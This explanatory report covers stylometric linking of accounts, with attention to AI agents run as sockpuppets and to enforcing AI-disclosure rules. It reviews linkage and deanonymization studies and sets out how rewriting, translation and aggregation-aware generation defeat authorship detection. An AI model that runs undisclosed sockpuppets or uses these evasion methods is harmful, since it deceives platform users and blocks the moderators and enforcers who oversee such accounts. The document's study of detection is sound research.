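# Linking AI-run review and social-media accounts by writing style, and what disclosure rules should require

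## What it means to link accounts by writing style, and what AI agents change

Stylometry is the measurement of writing habits, such as how often a writer uses particular letters, words and punctuation marks, to infer who wrote a text. Literary scholars use it on disputed works, and forensic linguists use it on criminal evidence. Online, it is used for linkage, which means comparing the writing of different accounts to decide whether they have the same author, even if nobody can name that author. Researchers developed linkage by studying human writers, such as reviewers on the ratings site Yelp. The method assumes that a person who opens a second account keeps the same writing habits.

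AI agents make that assumption less reliable. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so it can post and reply without a person approving each action. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and controls its accounts. An operator can use agents to run sockpuppets, accounts that appear independent but belong to one party. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) lists sockpuppet agents among the abuses whose victims have no direct way to reach the party responsible.

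A disclosure rule is a legal or platform duty to say that AI runs an account or wrote a message. Honest operators can comply, but someone has to find the accounts of those who don't, and an outsider often has only the posts as evidence.

### Attribution, verification and linkage

A stylometric method turns each text into a list of numbers and calculates a similarity score from how close two lists are. In the older approach, a researcher chooses which features to count. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) surveys these features, which range from word frequencies and sentence grammar to a text's layout and the vocabulary of its subject. In newer systems, a neural network learns from examples how to produce the numbers. With either approach, how useful the score is depends on the task.

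Attribution means choosing the author of a text from known candidates. The set of candidates is closed if it is certain to include the true author and open if it may not, in which case the method needs a way to reject every candidate. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of texts for which the method's first choice is correct. It means little without the number of candidates, since random guessing is right 12.5% of the time with eight authors and 0.001% of the time with 100,000.

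Verification tests whether the same person wrote two texts. It needs no list of suspects, so it also works on previously unseen authors. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) uses attribution to link trafficking adverts to advertisers already on file, and verification to detect new advertisers.

Four measures describe how well verification works:

- Recall is the share of true pairs that the method finds.
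- The false-positive rate is the share of unrelated pairs that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged pairs that really have one author.
- ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, with 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for perfect ranking.

Whoever runs the method chooses the score above which a pair counts as a match. A stricter threshold lowers the false-positive rate but also loses some true pairs. ROC-AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds. Unlike precision, it stays the same whether true pairs make up half the data or a billionth of it. For this reason, *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* (2026) adds a precision-based score to ROC-AUC when it tests who wrote students' programs.

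Same-author pairs make up a much larger share of many benchmarks than of any real platform. For *When Writing Style Drifts*, Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) built more than 150,000 pairs of texts from a German fan-fiction site, half of them by the same author. They also warn against the popular comparison of style to a fingerprint, because style shifts with audience, topic, medium and age. F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by up to 0.21 as the time between two texts increased towards ten years.

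Linking accounts across a platform is harder than choosing among known candidates or judging a given pair of texts, because the method has to search everything. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) measured the drop in performance with a benchmark in ten languages. Its best verifier, a small open model from the Llama family, reached a ROC-AUC of 0.968. At the threshold where it missed true pairs as often as it flagged unrelated ones, both error rates were 7.6%. Yet when the same model had to search 21,808 candidate texts for one by the same author, it put a correct text in its top five only 24.7% of the time.

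The two results are consistent, because a false-positive rate of 7.6% over 21,808 candidates produces more than 1,600 false matches for every query. However, the benchmark compares single documents, more than half of them no longer than 100 tokens (word fragments), and an account with fifty posts offers much more text to measure.

### What produces an AI-run account's text

When a person writes under two names, the same habits shape the writing under both, whereas an agent's model, configuration and operator all shape its posts.

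Most of an AI agent's writing habits come from its model. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, gave identical essay prompts to six current models and found that contractions such as "don't" ranged from about 1,200 to more than 30,000 per million words. They argue that each model has something like an idiolect, one person's way of using a language. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, could tell which of eight model families had written a response 81% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. Fully paraphrasing the responses cut accuracy to 72%, and also removing formatting, capitals and punctuation cut it to 56%. Related models were harder to tell apart, with accuracy of 61% to 72% between pairs of Llama models, against 50% for guessing.

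The configuration is what the operator gives the agent to work from: a system prompt (standing instructions), a persona file, memory and settings. It changes the text but leaves traces of the model's own style. *Forty Questions* (2026) identified fourteen models from among 94 candidates by asking each one 31 short questions four times. The success rate was 100% with no system prompt and 91% when the prompt gave the model the persona of "Ava, a friendly assistant". That test requires questioning the model, which a reader of hotel reviews cannot do. But *LLMpedia* (2026) found that function words, such as "of" and "the", appeared at nearly constant rates across personas, which suggests that the model's style also persists in ordinary prose.

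An agent's memory can affect its writing style more than its persona does. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), when a model was given a conversation written by another model, its replies moved towards the other model's style. When the researchers rewrote the conversation in the style of a third model, the replies moved towards that style. So an agent that rereads its old posts may keep its own style, partly independent of the underlying model.

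The operator may write none of this text. Chocron and colleagues describe an operator who controls the agent's goals, prompt, tools and loop, and who can alter content on its way to the model. The operator's own habits reach the reader only through those choices, if at all. The main change agents bring is that the most visible habits in the text now belong to a product that thousands of unrelated customers rent.

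"The same AI agent" is therefore an ambiguous phrase. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself, brings in agents built on other companies' models and ends up implicated in a computer crime. They ask how many AI actors the story contains, and there is no obvious number. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) relays six candidates for what one AI "self" might be, among them the trained weights, a single running instance and a recurring character. For accounts on a platform, it is enough to keep three findings apart:

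- A model-level link says that accounts use the same model.
- A configuration-level link says that they use the same prompt, persona, memory or settings.
- An operator-level link says that the same party controls them.

None of these guarantees another. Two strangers can rent the same model. They can also copy the same persona file from a public website, in which case even a correct configuration-level link connects accounts with different operators. Conversely, one operator can write a separate persona for every account, or split the accounts between two models, so that they share no common configuration.

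An enforcer of a disclosure rule needs the operator-level link to establish who had the duty to disclose and how many accounts that duty covered. A single unlabelled post can break the rule, but proving that requires evidence that AI wrote the post, which is a separate problem from linking accounts. Arbel and colleagues call tying an AI's actions to a human principal "thin" identification, and compare it to the checks banks make to establish who their customers are. They consider it a precondition for holding anybody liable.

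The evidence linking an agent to the customer who runs it is split between the platform and the vendor, the company that hosts the model and holds the customer's account. The platform sees accounts and posts, while the vendor sees the agent's calls to the model but not where the text ends up. Chocron and colleagues conclude that neither can connect an agent to a customer from its own observations alone. Writing style is attractive because it seems to offer platforms a way around this gap.

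### Forty accounts among 100,000

In a hypothetical case, one operator runs forty accounts through one vendor-hosted model on a platform with 100,000 accounts. Twenty post hotel reviews, and the other twenty comment on a local planning dispute. For simplicity, every other account belongs to a different person. A moderator wants to find the forty using a stylometric method that scores any pair of accounts.

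Among 100,000 accounts, there are about 5 billion pairs (100,000 × 99,999 ÷ 2), of which 780 are true pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2). Suppose the method is very good, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It would find about 702 of the true pairs, but it would also flag about 500,000 unrelated ones. Its precision would be 702 out of roughly 500,700, or about 0.14%, so the moderator would check more than 700 flagged pairs for each real one.

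In general, if π is the share of pairs that are true, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f).

Here π is about 1.6 in 10 million, and f has to be similarly small before a flag is good evidence of a real link. For a flagged pair to have even odds of being real, the method could make only 702 false links in 5 billion pairs, a rate of about 1.4 in 10 million. That is about 700 times lower than the rate assumed above, which was already 760 times lower than AuthBench's 7.6%.

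Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) use a formula of the same kind in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, and their results are the best reason to think accounts can be linked despite this arithmetic. They matched LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the technology forum Hacker News. At 90% precision, recall fell only from 68% to 55% as the pool grew from 1,000 candidates to 89,000. On split Reddit histories, one version of their system still found about 9% of the possible matches at the same precision when only one user in 10,000 had a match, so very low error rates are possible. But the system relied mainly on what people revealed about themselves, such as jobs, schools, interests and opinions. Someone running forty AI personas can invent a different life for each, and this evidence would then count against a common operator.

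Searching a short list of accounts changes the result far more than using a better method would. For example, a complaint or a burst of sign-ups on one day could narrow the search to a short list that still contains all forty accounts.

| Accounts on the list | Pairs to compare | False links at a 0.01% rate | Precision at 0.01% | Precision at AuthBench's 7.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 500,000 | 0.14% | 0.0002% |
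| 10,000 | 50 million | 5,000 | 12% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 50 | 93% | 1.9% |
| 200 | 19,900 | 2 | 99.7% | 33% |

Every row of the table has the same number of true links, but the number of unrelated pairs falls with the square of the number of accounts. At 200 accounts, one in three of the links that even the weaker method reports is real, which gives the moderator a workable start for an investigation.

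How the list is compiled matters, though. Accounts that a moderator picks out because they all praise the same hotel will use similar vocabulary whoever runs them, so the false-positive rate among them is probably higher than on the platform as a whole. A list of hotel reviewers also includes only half of the operation's accounts. Of the 780 true pairs, 190 join two hotel reviewers, 190 join two planning commenters, and 400, more than half, join one of each. Verification is known to be weaker for pairs that write about different subjects.

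The pair-by-pair arithmetic overstates the difficulty in one respect. If the 500,000 false links fell at random, each account would have about ten of them, while each of the forty would have about 35 links to the other 39. A search for tightly linked groups would then easily find the forty.

Some authors are falsely matched more often than others. Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, searched 111,396 Reddit authors with five systems and counted how often each author came up for texts by somebody else. With the worst system, one author appeared in the top ten 39 times as often as expected if matches were spread evenly. With the most accurate system, the figure was still nearly ten times. Authors whose style was closest to the average were at greatest risk.

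Accounts that share a model are likely to bunch in the same way, and more tightly. Suppose 5,000 other people on the platform also post through the operator's model, each with one account. A perfect detector of model-level links would join their accounts and the operator's 40 into one group, which contains about 12.7 million pairs. Only 780 of those pairs, or one in about 16,000, share an operator. On a network where agents write everything, such as Moltbook, a moderator should expect to find such large groups first.

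## The Yelp study and later work on linking human accounts

Mishari Almishari and Gene Tsudik, computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, tried to match anonymous Yelp reviews to the people who wrote them. They reported the results in *Exploring Linkablility of Community Reviewing* (2011) and published a revised version as *Exploring Linkability of User Reviews* (2012). They matched reviews very accurately, but the test was easier than finding real sockpuppets.

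The Yelp study used 1,076,850 reviews by 1,997 contributors. Each contributor had written at least 330 reviews, with an average of 539, and the average review was 149 words long. The researchers shuffled each contributor's reviews, set 60 aside as an "anonymous record" and kept the rest as the "identified record". The task was to take between 1 and 60 reviews from an anonymous record and identify the contributor who wrote them. Random guessing would succeed 0.05% of the time.

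The Yelp study used four kinds of evidence: how often each letter appeared, how often each pair of adjacent letters appeared, the star ratings, and the category of business under review. The researchers discarded punctuation, digits and spaces. They intended the letter counts only as a baseline, because they expected letter frequencies to be similar for everyone writing in English. They also tried three-letter sequences and word stems, which mostly did worse.

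### Comparing letter frequencies

The study used two methods. Naive Bayes treats every letter in the anonymous record as an independent draw from a contributor's habits. For a contributor C and a record made up of the letters T₁ to Tₙ, it calculates

score(C) = P(T₁ | C) × P(T₂ | C) × … × P(Tₙ | C),

where

P(T | C) = (number of times T occurs in C's identified record + 1) ÷ (number of letters in that record + number of possible letters).

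The added 1 stops a letter that C never used from turning the whole score into zero. The contributor with the highest score wins.

The other method turns both records into lists of frequencies, P and Q, and measures the distance between them. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × log(P(i) ÷ Q(i)),

with the sum running over all letters. Its value depends on which record comes first, so the researchers averaged the two directions:

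distance = ½ × [D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P)].

Identical frequencies give a distance of zero, and the contributor at the smallest distance wins.

Suppose that the alphabet has only three letters and that there are two candidates, Ann and Ben.

| Record | e | a | o | Frequencies after adding 1 to each count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, identified | 59 | 29 | 9 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Ben, identified | 39 | 29 | 29 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 |
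| Anonymous | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 |

Under Naive Bayes, Ann's score is 0.60¹⁰ × 0.30⁵ × 0.10² and Ben's is 0.40¹⁰ × 0.30⁵ × 0.30², so Ann's is about 6.4 times Ben's. The letter "a" makes no difference because both use it equally often. The symmetric distance, with natural logarithms, is 0.012 to Ann and 0.076 to Ben, so Ann is the better match under both methods.

Doubling the length of the anonymous record while keeping the same proportions would square Ann's advantage under Naive Bayes, to about 41 to 1. Small differences in habit add up this way, so the results depended heavily on how many reviews the method had.

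With single letters, both methods picked the right contributor for about 19% of records of 10 reviews, 59% of records of 30 and 83% of records of 60. Naive Bayes did much better with letter pairs, picking the right contributor 11.7% of the time from a single review, 62.9% from 5, 87.5% from 10 and 97.1% from 20. The Kullback-Leibler method needed more text to estimate the frequencies of the 676 possible pairs, so its accuracy was only 1.9% with 10 reviews but rose to 99.2% with 60.

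Star ratings and business categories identified far fewer contributors. With 60 reviews, ratings identified 2.5% under Naive Bayes and 1.9% under Kullback-Leibler, and categories identified 13.6% and 4.7%. They were more useful when both were added to single letters, which raised the Naive Bayes result from 83% to 96%.

### Split accounts and separate accounts

Everybody in the Yelp data was a heavy user, and most accounts on a review site have far fewer than 330 reviews. The researchers tested part of this problem by cutting each identified record to the same number of reviews as the anonymous one. The Kullback-Leibler method, using letter pairs, ratings and categories together, still linked 97.1% of contributors with 60 reviews in each record, 74.5% with 30 and 50.1% with 20. Naive Bayes fell to 62.4% even with 60.

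They raised the result for 20 reviews to around 70% by matching all the records together. The procedure accepts the closest pair of records in the whole collection, removes both, and repeats. This works only if each contributor has exactly one anonymous record, which by definition is not the case with sockpuppets.

The candidate set was also closed. A more serious problem is that both records came from the same account. Because the researchers shuffled the reviews before splitting them, the two halves covered the same years and similar kinds of business. Letter frequencies reflect subject matter as well as style, so someone who mostly reviews pizzerias will use the letter z often in both halves. Also, nobody in the data was trying to look like two people. The study therefore established that a prolific reviewer's texts resemble each other more than they resemble those of 1,996 others, but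 it didn't test whether the method could find a sockpuppet.

Afroz, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues raised this objection to the Yelp work and similar studies in *Doppelgänger Finder* (2014). When they tried such methods on accounts that really were separate, such as several blogs by one author, accuracy fell. Authors who wrote about different topics in different places were harder to recognise.

Their own method compares every pair of accounts. For accounts A and B, it trains a classifier on every account except A and calculates the probability that A's posts belong to B. It then repeats this with A and B swapped, combines the two probabilities and flags the pair if the result is high enough. It found 94% of true pairs with 90% precision on blogs, and 82% with 85% precision on leaked databases from criminal forums.

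Those linkage results depended on a lot of text. Researchers at the time generally wanted about 4,500 words per author, and on Carders, a German forum for stolen credit cards, only 682 of 8,425 members had written that much. Among those members, Afroz and colleagues linked at least ten pairs of accounts that nobody had previously connected. One user had been creating accounts to sell to other members. In such a case, a correct stylistic link leads to the person who wrote the old posts, who may no longer control the account.

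If a person had typed all the posts in the forty-account example, the twenty hotel-review accounts would resemble the Yelp data fairly closely. Each has 60 reviews, so comparing letter pairs might well link them. If a model writes the reviews, the same method would probably also link these accounts to the 5,000 other people who post through that model.

### Linking accounts across websites

Connecting the hotel reviewers to the planning commenters would mean comparing different kinds of writing. Almishari, Oguz and Tsudik (2016) studied a similar problem in *Trilateral Large-Scale OSN Account Linkability Study*, using accounts on Yelp, Twitter and the photo site Flickr. They knew which accounts belonged together because an earlier research team had run ten million email addresses through the sites' friend-finding tools and noted which accounts shared an address. After dropping accounts with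 fewer than 1,000 words, they had 153 people with accounts on both Yelp and Twitter, 299 on Twitter and Flickr, and 55 on Yelp and Flickr.

Using simple comparisons among 1,000 candidates, the researchers found the right Twitter account for 59% of Yelp users, but the right Yelp account for only 11% of Twitter users. They then compared one type of feature at a time, such as letter sequences or function words, and discarded the less similar half of the candidates after each step. This raised the figures to 88% and 63%.

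| Search | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Flickr to Twitter | 94% | 86% | 54% |
| From Yelp to Twitter | 88% | 77% | 18% |
| From Twitter to Yelp | 63% | 45% | not tested |
| From Yelp to Flickr | 66% | 29% | not tested |

The largest searches left out four-letter sequences because the computer ran short of memory. Without them, the figures for 10,000 candidates were 80% from Flickr and 68% from Yelp, so the drop from Yelp to Twitter was still very steep. By contrast, the researchers report that a 2014 study of Twitter alone linked nearly all records among 10,000 authors.

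Even these figures probably overstate how well accounts can be linked in practice. Every account in the search had a match among the candidates, and people who register two accounts with the same email address are presumably making little effort to keep them separate.

Later systems combine style with other evidence. *StyleLink* (Xu and Fung, 2025) matched accounts on X and the location-sharing site Foursquare using 274 style features and the network of who follows whom. It ranked the right account in the top ten for 55% to 58% of users, depending on the version. Removing any one group of style features lowered that figure by 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points. However, the system is trained on pairs of accounts already known to match, which a moderator facing a new operation does not have.

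### Rewriting to avoid linkage

The Yelp researchers also studied how reviewers could evade their methods. *Fighting Authorship Linkability with Crowdsourcing* (Almishari, Oguz and Tsudik, 2014) first develops a stronger linker. The researchers tested sets of style features on 40 of the Yelp contributors, using 5 anonymous and 95 identified reviews from each. A standard collection of 22 types of feature, combined, identified 52.5% of them. Three-letter sequences alone identified 91%, apparently because the extra features added more noise than information when there was so little text. Three-letter sequences plus pairs of grammatical categories, such as an adjective followed by a noun, still identified 77.5% of the 40 when the researchers added other contributors to bring the pool to 1,000 candidates.

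They then paid strangers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, an average of 12 cents to rewrite each anonymous review. Accuracy among 1,000 candidates fell from 77.5% (31 of 40 authors) to 10% (4 of 40). Most workers kept a review's overall structure but reordered sentences and swapped in synonyms. Other workers compared the rewrites with the originals and rated them an average of 4.29 out of 5 for preserving the meaning.

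Machine translation was free but damaged the text more. The researchers used Google's translator to pass each review through a random series of languages and back into English. Accuracy fell to 42.5% with four intermediate languages and 25% with nine. The nine-language versions scored 2.85 for readability. Workers who repaired them raised that to 4.12 without making the authors easier to identify.

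These results are from 2014, and a language model can now rewrite reviews without crowd workers or translation through a chain of languages. The researchers rewrote only the anonymous reviews. They left the identified records in their original wording and didn't retrain the linker on rewritten text. The experiment therefore covers a person who disguises one account and leaves another unchanged. It didn't test an operator who sends the text of all forty accounts through one model, which changes both sides of every comparison.

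Rewriting each post separately may also leave a pattern across the account, since many posts together form a profile of their author. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) therefore selects replacement texts as a group. Imitating a particular person is a different problem from hiding. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports in its title that telling a model to write like a given author isn't enough to fool a verifier.

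### Learned style embeddings

The studies so far mostly used features that researchers had chosen. A neural network can instead learn to represent a text as a list of numbers, called an embedding.

A widely used system of this kind is LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations), which dates from 2021. Its neural network converts several excerpts from one author into a single list of 512 numbers. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) describes a version trained on more than 300 million Reddit comments by a million users. Training adjusts the network so that samples from the same user produce similar lists and samples from different users produce dissimilar ones, without anyone specifying which writing habits to use.

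The Reddit-trained model LUAR needs much less text than the methods of the 2010s. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) tested it on blogs and measured a ROC-AUC of 0.76 from a single post and 0.96 from five. A baseline that counted words, weighting rare ones more heavily, reached only 0.54. LUAR also remains competitive with other style models. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compared six and singled out the LUAR version trained on a million Reddit users.

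How well the embeddings transfer to a new website depends on the network's training data. In *Layered Insights* (2025), LUAR ranked the right Amazon reviewer in its top eight 72% of the time when trained on Reddit, not far below the 83% when trained on Amazon. But when trained only on fan fiction, it found the right Reddit user 15% of the time, compared with 70% when trained on Reddit. A vendor's accuracy figure from one platform is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the tool will be on another.

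Learned embeddings haven't solved the problem of separating style from subject matter either. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) states that complete separation may be impossible. If one user always writes about cycling, cycling vocabulary helps a network recognise that user during training.

*Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026) notes that style features learned from human authors also help to distinguish machine-written text from human text. This is some evidence that disclosure rules could be enforced on individual posts from AI-run accounts. The finding doesn't show whether the same features can tell apart text from two customers using the same model, because the features were learned from people, who have their own writing habits.

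### Sockpuppets on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has a large collection of cases in which one person secretly ran several accounts, which the Yelp study lacked. Editors who suspect sockpuppetry present their evidence to an administrator, who may also consult technical logs before deciding. Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, built a dataset from 23,610 of these investigations. Their text samples were the short messages in which editors describe their changes, along with article titles.

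In each test case, they trained a model on the group's most active account, then tested whether it could distinguish edits by the group's other accounts from edits that unrelated people had made to the same articles in the same period. Subject matter therefore helped much less than in the Yelp study. The test is also fairer than those in some earlier Wikipedia research, which trained on a mixture of the group's accounts and so included the culprit's writing under other names in the training data. A moderator who had found one of the forty accounts could do the same by training on that account and searching a short list for the rest.

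Because a single investigation contains so little text, the researchers used meta-learning, training a model across 12,194 investigations so that it could adapt to a new one from a few examples. On 1,355 other investigations, the model reached a ROC-AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for the same design without meta-learning. Its precision was 69% and its recall was 71%.

That precision comes from data in which sockpuppets made about a third of the edits, and it would be much lower in a search of the whole site. Some errors were unavoidable because nearly a quarter of the edits had no message. In other cases, the sockpuppets' messages followed a common convention, such as giving only the name of the section they had edited. The model learned this convention and also flagged innocent editors who followed it.

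Raszewski and De Kock conclude that their method can't replace human investigations, though it could supply extra evidence or suggest accounts to examine. Even this may be somewhat optimistic, because the dataset contains only sockpuppets that somebody caught, not those disguised well enough to avoid suspicion. The researchers also expect sockpuppet operators to use generative models to conceal their style or automate their edits, but leave testing against such models to future work.

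### Who gets the blame for a wrong match

An innocent person can lose an account because of a false link, so it matters whether some groups face a higher risk. Wyss and Overdorf (2025) investigated this in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media* with Reddit users who had stated their native language, gender or year of birth in the tag next to their username. They trained a classifier on about 5,000 words from each user and had it choose the author of later comments from groups of 4, 8 or 16 people.

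When the true author was among the candidates, error rates did not differ significantly between men, women and transgender users, between native and non-native speakers of English, or between Generation X and Generation Z. The mix of people in the group made no clear difference to accuracy either.

When the researchers removed the true author, however, the classifier had to choose someone else, and it tended to choose a person of the same gender, generation or language background as the true author. The effect of language was stronger when the non-native speakers all shared a first language. With only four candidates, some of the differences were no longer significant.

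The second test is closer to how a platform would use linkage. A moderator looking for a banned user's new account often can't know whether it is on the list of candidate accounts. If it isn't, and the banned user is, for example, a Polish speaker writing in English, other Polish speakers on the list face a higher risk of a false match. The size of that risk on a real platform is uncertain because the study covered long-standing users who wrote a lot in English, and its groups were tiny compared with a platform's membership.

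Wyss and Overdorf assume that people who write with generative AI do so consistently, and therefore expect it to change their own results little. This is plausible if those people use different tools, but less plausible if many use the same model.

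## Naming the author or the AI lab behind a single text

Stylometric methods such as those used on Yelp compare a text with samples of each candidate's writing. A large language model has processed much public writing during training, so it can try to name an author from memory. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models one text and one prompt, with no web access, writing samples or list of candidates. They asked each model to list key observations, each with a quotation and the author it suggested, then state the decisive factor, and finally give a name and a confidence between 0 and 1.

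One version of the prompt asks only whether a person or an AI wrote the text. With this version, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully AI-generated texts in a collection of about 36,000 documents, the same share as the commercial detector Pangram 4.1. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people. At that rate, checking one text from each of 95,000 people would produce about ten false alarms. Gemini also flagged 0.5% of the news articles that were published after its release and that Pangram labelled human. That rate would produce about 475 false alarms among the same 95,000 people, though AI may have written some of the flagged articles.

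An enforcer of a disclosure rule can therefore get fairly strong evidence that AI wrote a post, at least if the post is long, since the documents in the collection averaged 751 words. The evidence is weaker when AI rewrote or polished a person's draft. Carbon recognised such texts 81% of the time.

### Naming the lab

Desai and colleagues tested whether a model can also name the lab that developed an AI writer. They used 2,542 texts by 34 models that 11 labs released between September 2024 and October 2026. Nearly all of these models wrote 25 stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces. Five models then judged who had written each text.

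| Judging model | Right lab, texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right lab, texts from the other eight labs | Right exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Even the best judge, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, rarely identified which of a lab's models had written a text. It named the exact model for 64% of texts from the three oldest models, but for only one of the 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same lab instead.

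The judges gave similar descriptions of each of the three largest labs' texts. OpenAI's GPT models hedge their claims and omit the comma before "and" in a list, Claude puts spaces around dashes, and Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks. A platform's comment box may not preserve some of these marks, and Modarres and colleagues found that model families were harder to tell apart without formatting and punctuation.

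The texts were also longer than most social-media posts, with medians of 874 words for news articles and 2,008 for stories. Only 29 of the texts from the three largest labs had fewer than 500 words. Fable 5.2 identified the correct lab for all 29, but the sample is small, and the Yelp reviews were on average far shorter than these texts. Each writing model ran on its default settings, without the persona or system prompt that an operator might add.

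When Fable 5.2 answered "Anthropic", it was right only 51% of the time, and when it answered "OpenAI", 39%. It correctly identified nearly all the texts from those two labs' models, but it also attributed many other labs' texts to them. These precision figures depend on the mix of texts, and the test used about the same number from every model. Precision would be higher on a platform where most AI users post through the largest labs' models.

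The judges often mistook several other labs' models for Claude or GPT. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of texts by K2.6 to the Chinese lab Moonshot, but none of the texts by the next release, K3. The three strongest judges each attributed at least 89% of K3's texts to Claude, and they did the same with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Zhipu. They attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and two recent MiniMax models to GPT.

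Distillation, or training a new model on an existing model's outputs, would explain this, because the new model can pick up the old one's style. Desai and colleagues cite a report by US agencies that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, and testimony by Elon Musk that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. However, a judge might also name a well-known lab by default whenever it doesn't recognise a text.

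To check, the researchers compared the models with Burrows' Delta, a stylometric measure that involves no language model. They counted the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting. They then converted each count into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for all texts. The distance between models A and B is the average difference across the 166 features:

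distance(A, B) = (1 ÷ 166) × Σ |z(A) − z(B)|.

The style distance between two random halves of one model's texts is about 0.2. With one exception, the newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax releases were 0.21 to 0.24 from the nearest model of a large lab, while the same labs' earlier releases were at least 0.27 away. Kimi K3's style is therefore almost as close to a Claude model's as two halves of its own texts are to each other. The judges attributed a model's texts to Claude more often when its style was closer to Claude's than to GPT's, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The resemblance is therefore real, but a measure of style can't show what caused it.

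A lab's name is even weaker evidence for linking accounts than a model-level link, because it doesn't show which of the lab's models wrote the text. In the forty-account example, Fable 5.2 might well attribute all forty accounts to the same lab, but it would do the same for anyone else on the platform who uses one of that lab's models, and the largest labs have millions of customers.

An investigator could use the lab identified from the text to decide which vendor to approach. But if the operator used Kimi K3, the lab identified would be Anthropic, which would have no record of the operator's API calls.

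### Naming the person

Desai and colleagues also asked models to name the person who wrote each of 18,677 texts. To make sure no model had seen a text alongside its author's name, they used texts that were private or too recent to be in the training data.

The largest set contains 15,136 reviews by 3,342 reviewers for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The conference never published the reviews or the reviewers' identities. Hal Daumé III, one of the researchers, had co-chaired the conference programme and ran this part alone, with approval from an ethics board. Another set contains 1,258 Reddit comments by 860 users from autumn 2026. Each comment has at least 200 words of the user's own text.

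Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the conference reviews and the right username for 31% of the Reddit comments. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier, scored 49% and 17%. The Yelp study's letter-pair method identified the right author from a single review only 12% of the time, even with samples of every candidate's writing.

Accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose further, from 55% to 76%, when the prompt included the list of 3,672 reviewer names that ICML has published. The maximum possible was 84%, because some reviewers had opted out of the public list.

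Accuracy depended mostly on how familiar the author was to the model. The researchers measured familiarity by giving each model only a name or username and asking for a rating from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named the author of 76% of reviews by people it rated 3 and of no reviews by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it named the author of 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the same community over the past year, 13% for users with 1 to 50 posts and 2% for users with none.

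Fable 5.2 also identified more of the less familiar people when it reasoned for longer. Among Reddit users it rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. For the most familiar users, accuracy stayed near 90%.

Fable 5.2's reported confidence also helped identify which of its answers were correct. On the public texts, it reported at least 25% confidence for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. That quarter contained about four-fifths of all its correct answers. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong names given with at least 80% confidence. The overall accuracy of 31% therefore understates the danger, because a user can discard the low-confidence answers and keep mostly correct names.

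Much of the evidence that identifies an author is subject matter rather than style. Fable 5.2 named the author for 80% of public journal reviews in which reviewers cited their own work, but for only 17% of the rest. A test on 34 recent computer-science papers tried to separate topic from text. Given only five keywords and asked to name two researchers working on the problem, Opus 5.5 named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, it did so 53% of the time. Given the full text and asked to name the author, it succeeded 76% of the time. The sample was small, but knowing who works on a topic evidently explains a good part of the result.

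Like the Yelp study, the Reddit test matched people only with their own accounts, so it doesn't show how often a model would recognise someone who opens a second account to write about something else. The researchers also chose communities with many long posts, and results ranged from 79% in a C++ programming forum to 13% in an anthropology forum.

### Texts that AI wrote or rewrote

Desai and colleagues sorted 1,559 recent journal reviews by Pangram's label and asked Fable 5.2 who had signed each one. Its accuracy fell sharply when AI had written the review.

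| Pangram's label | Reviews | Fable 5.2 named the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 571 | 45.4% |
| Mixed | 218 | 23.8% |
| AI | 770 | 3.5% |

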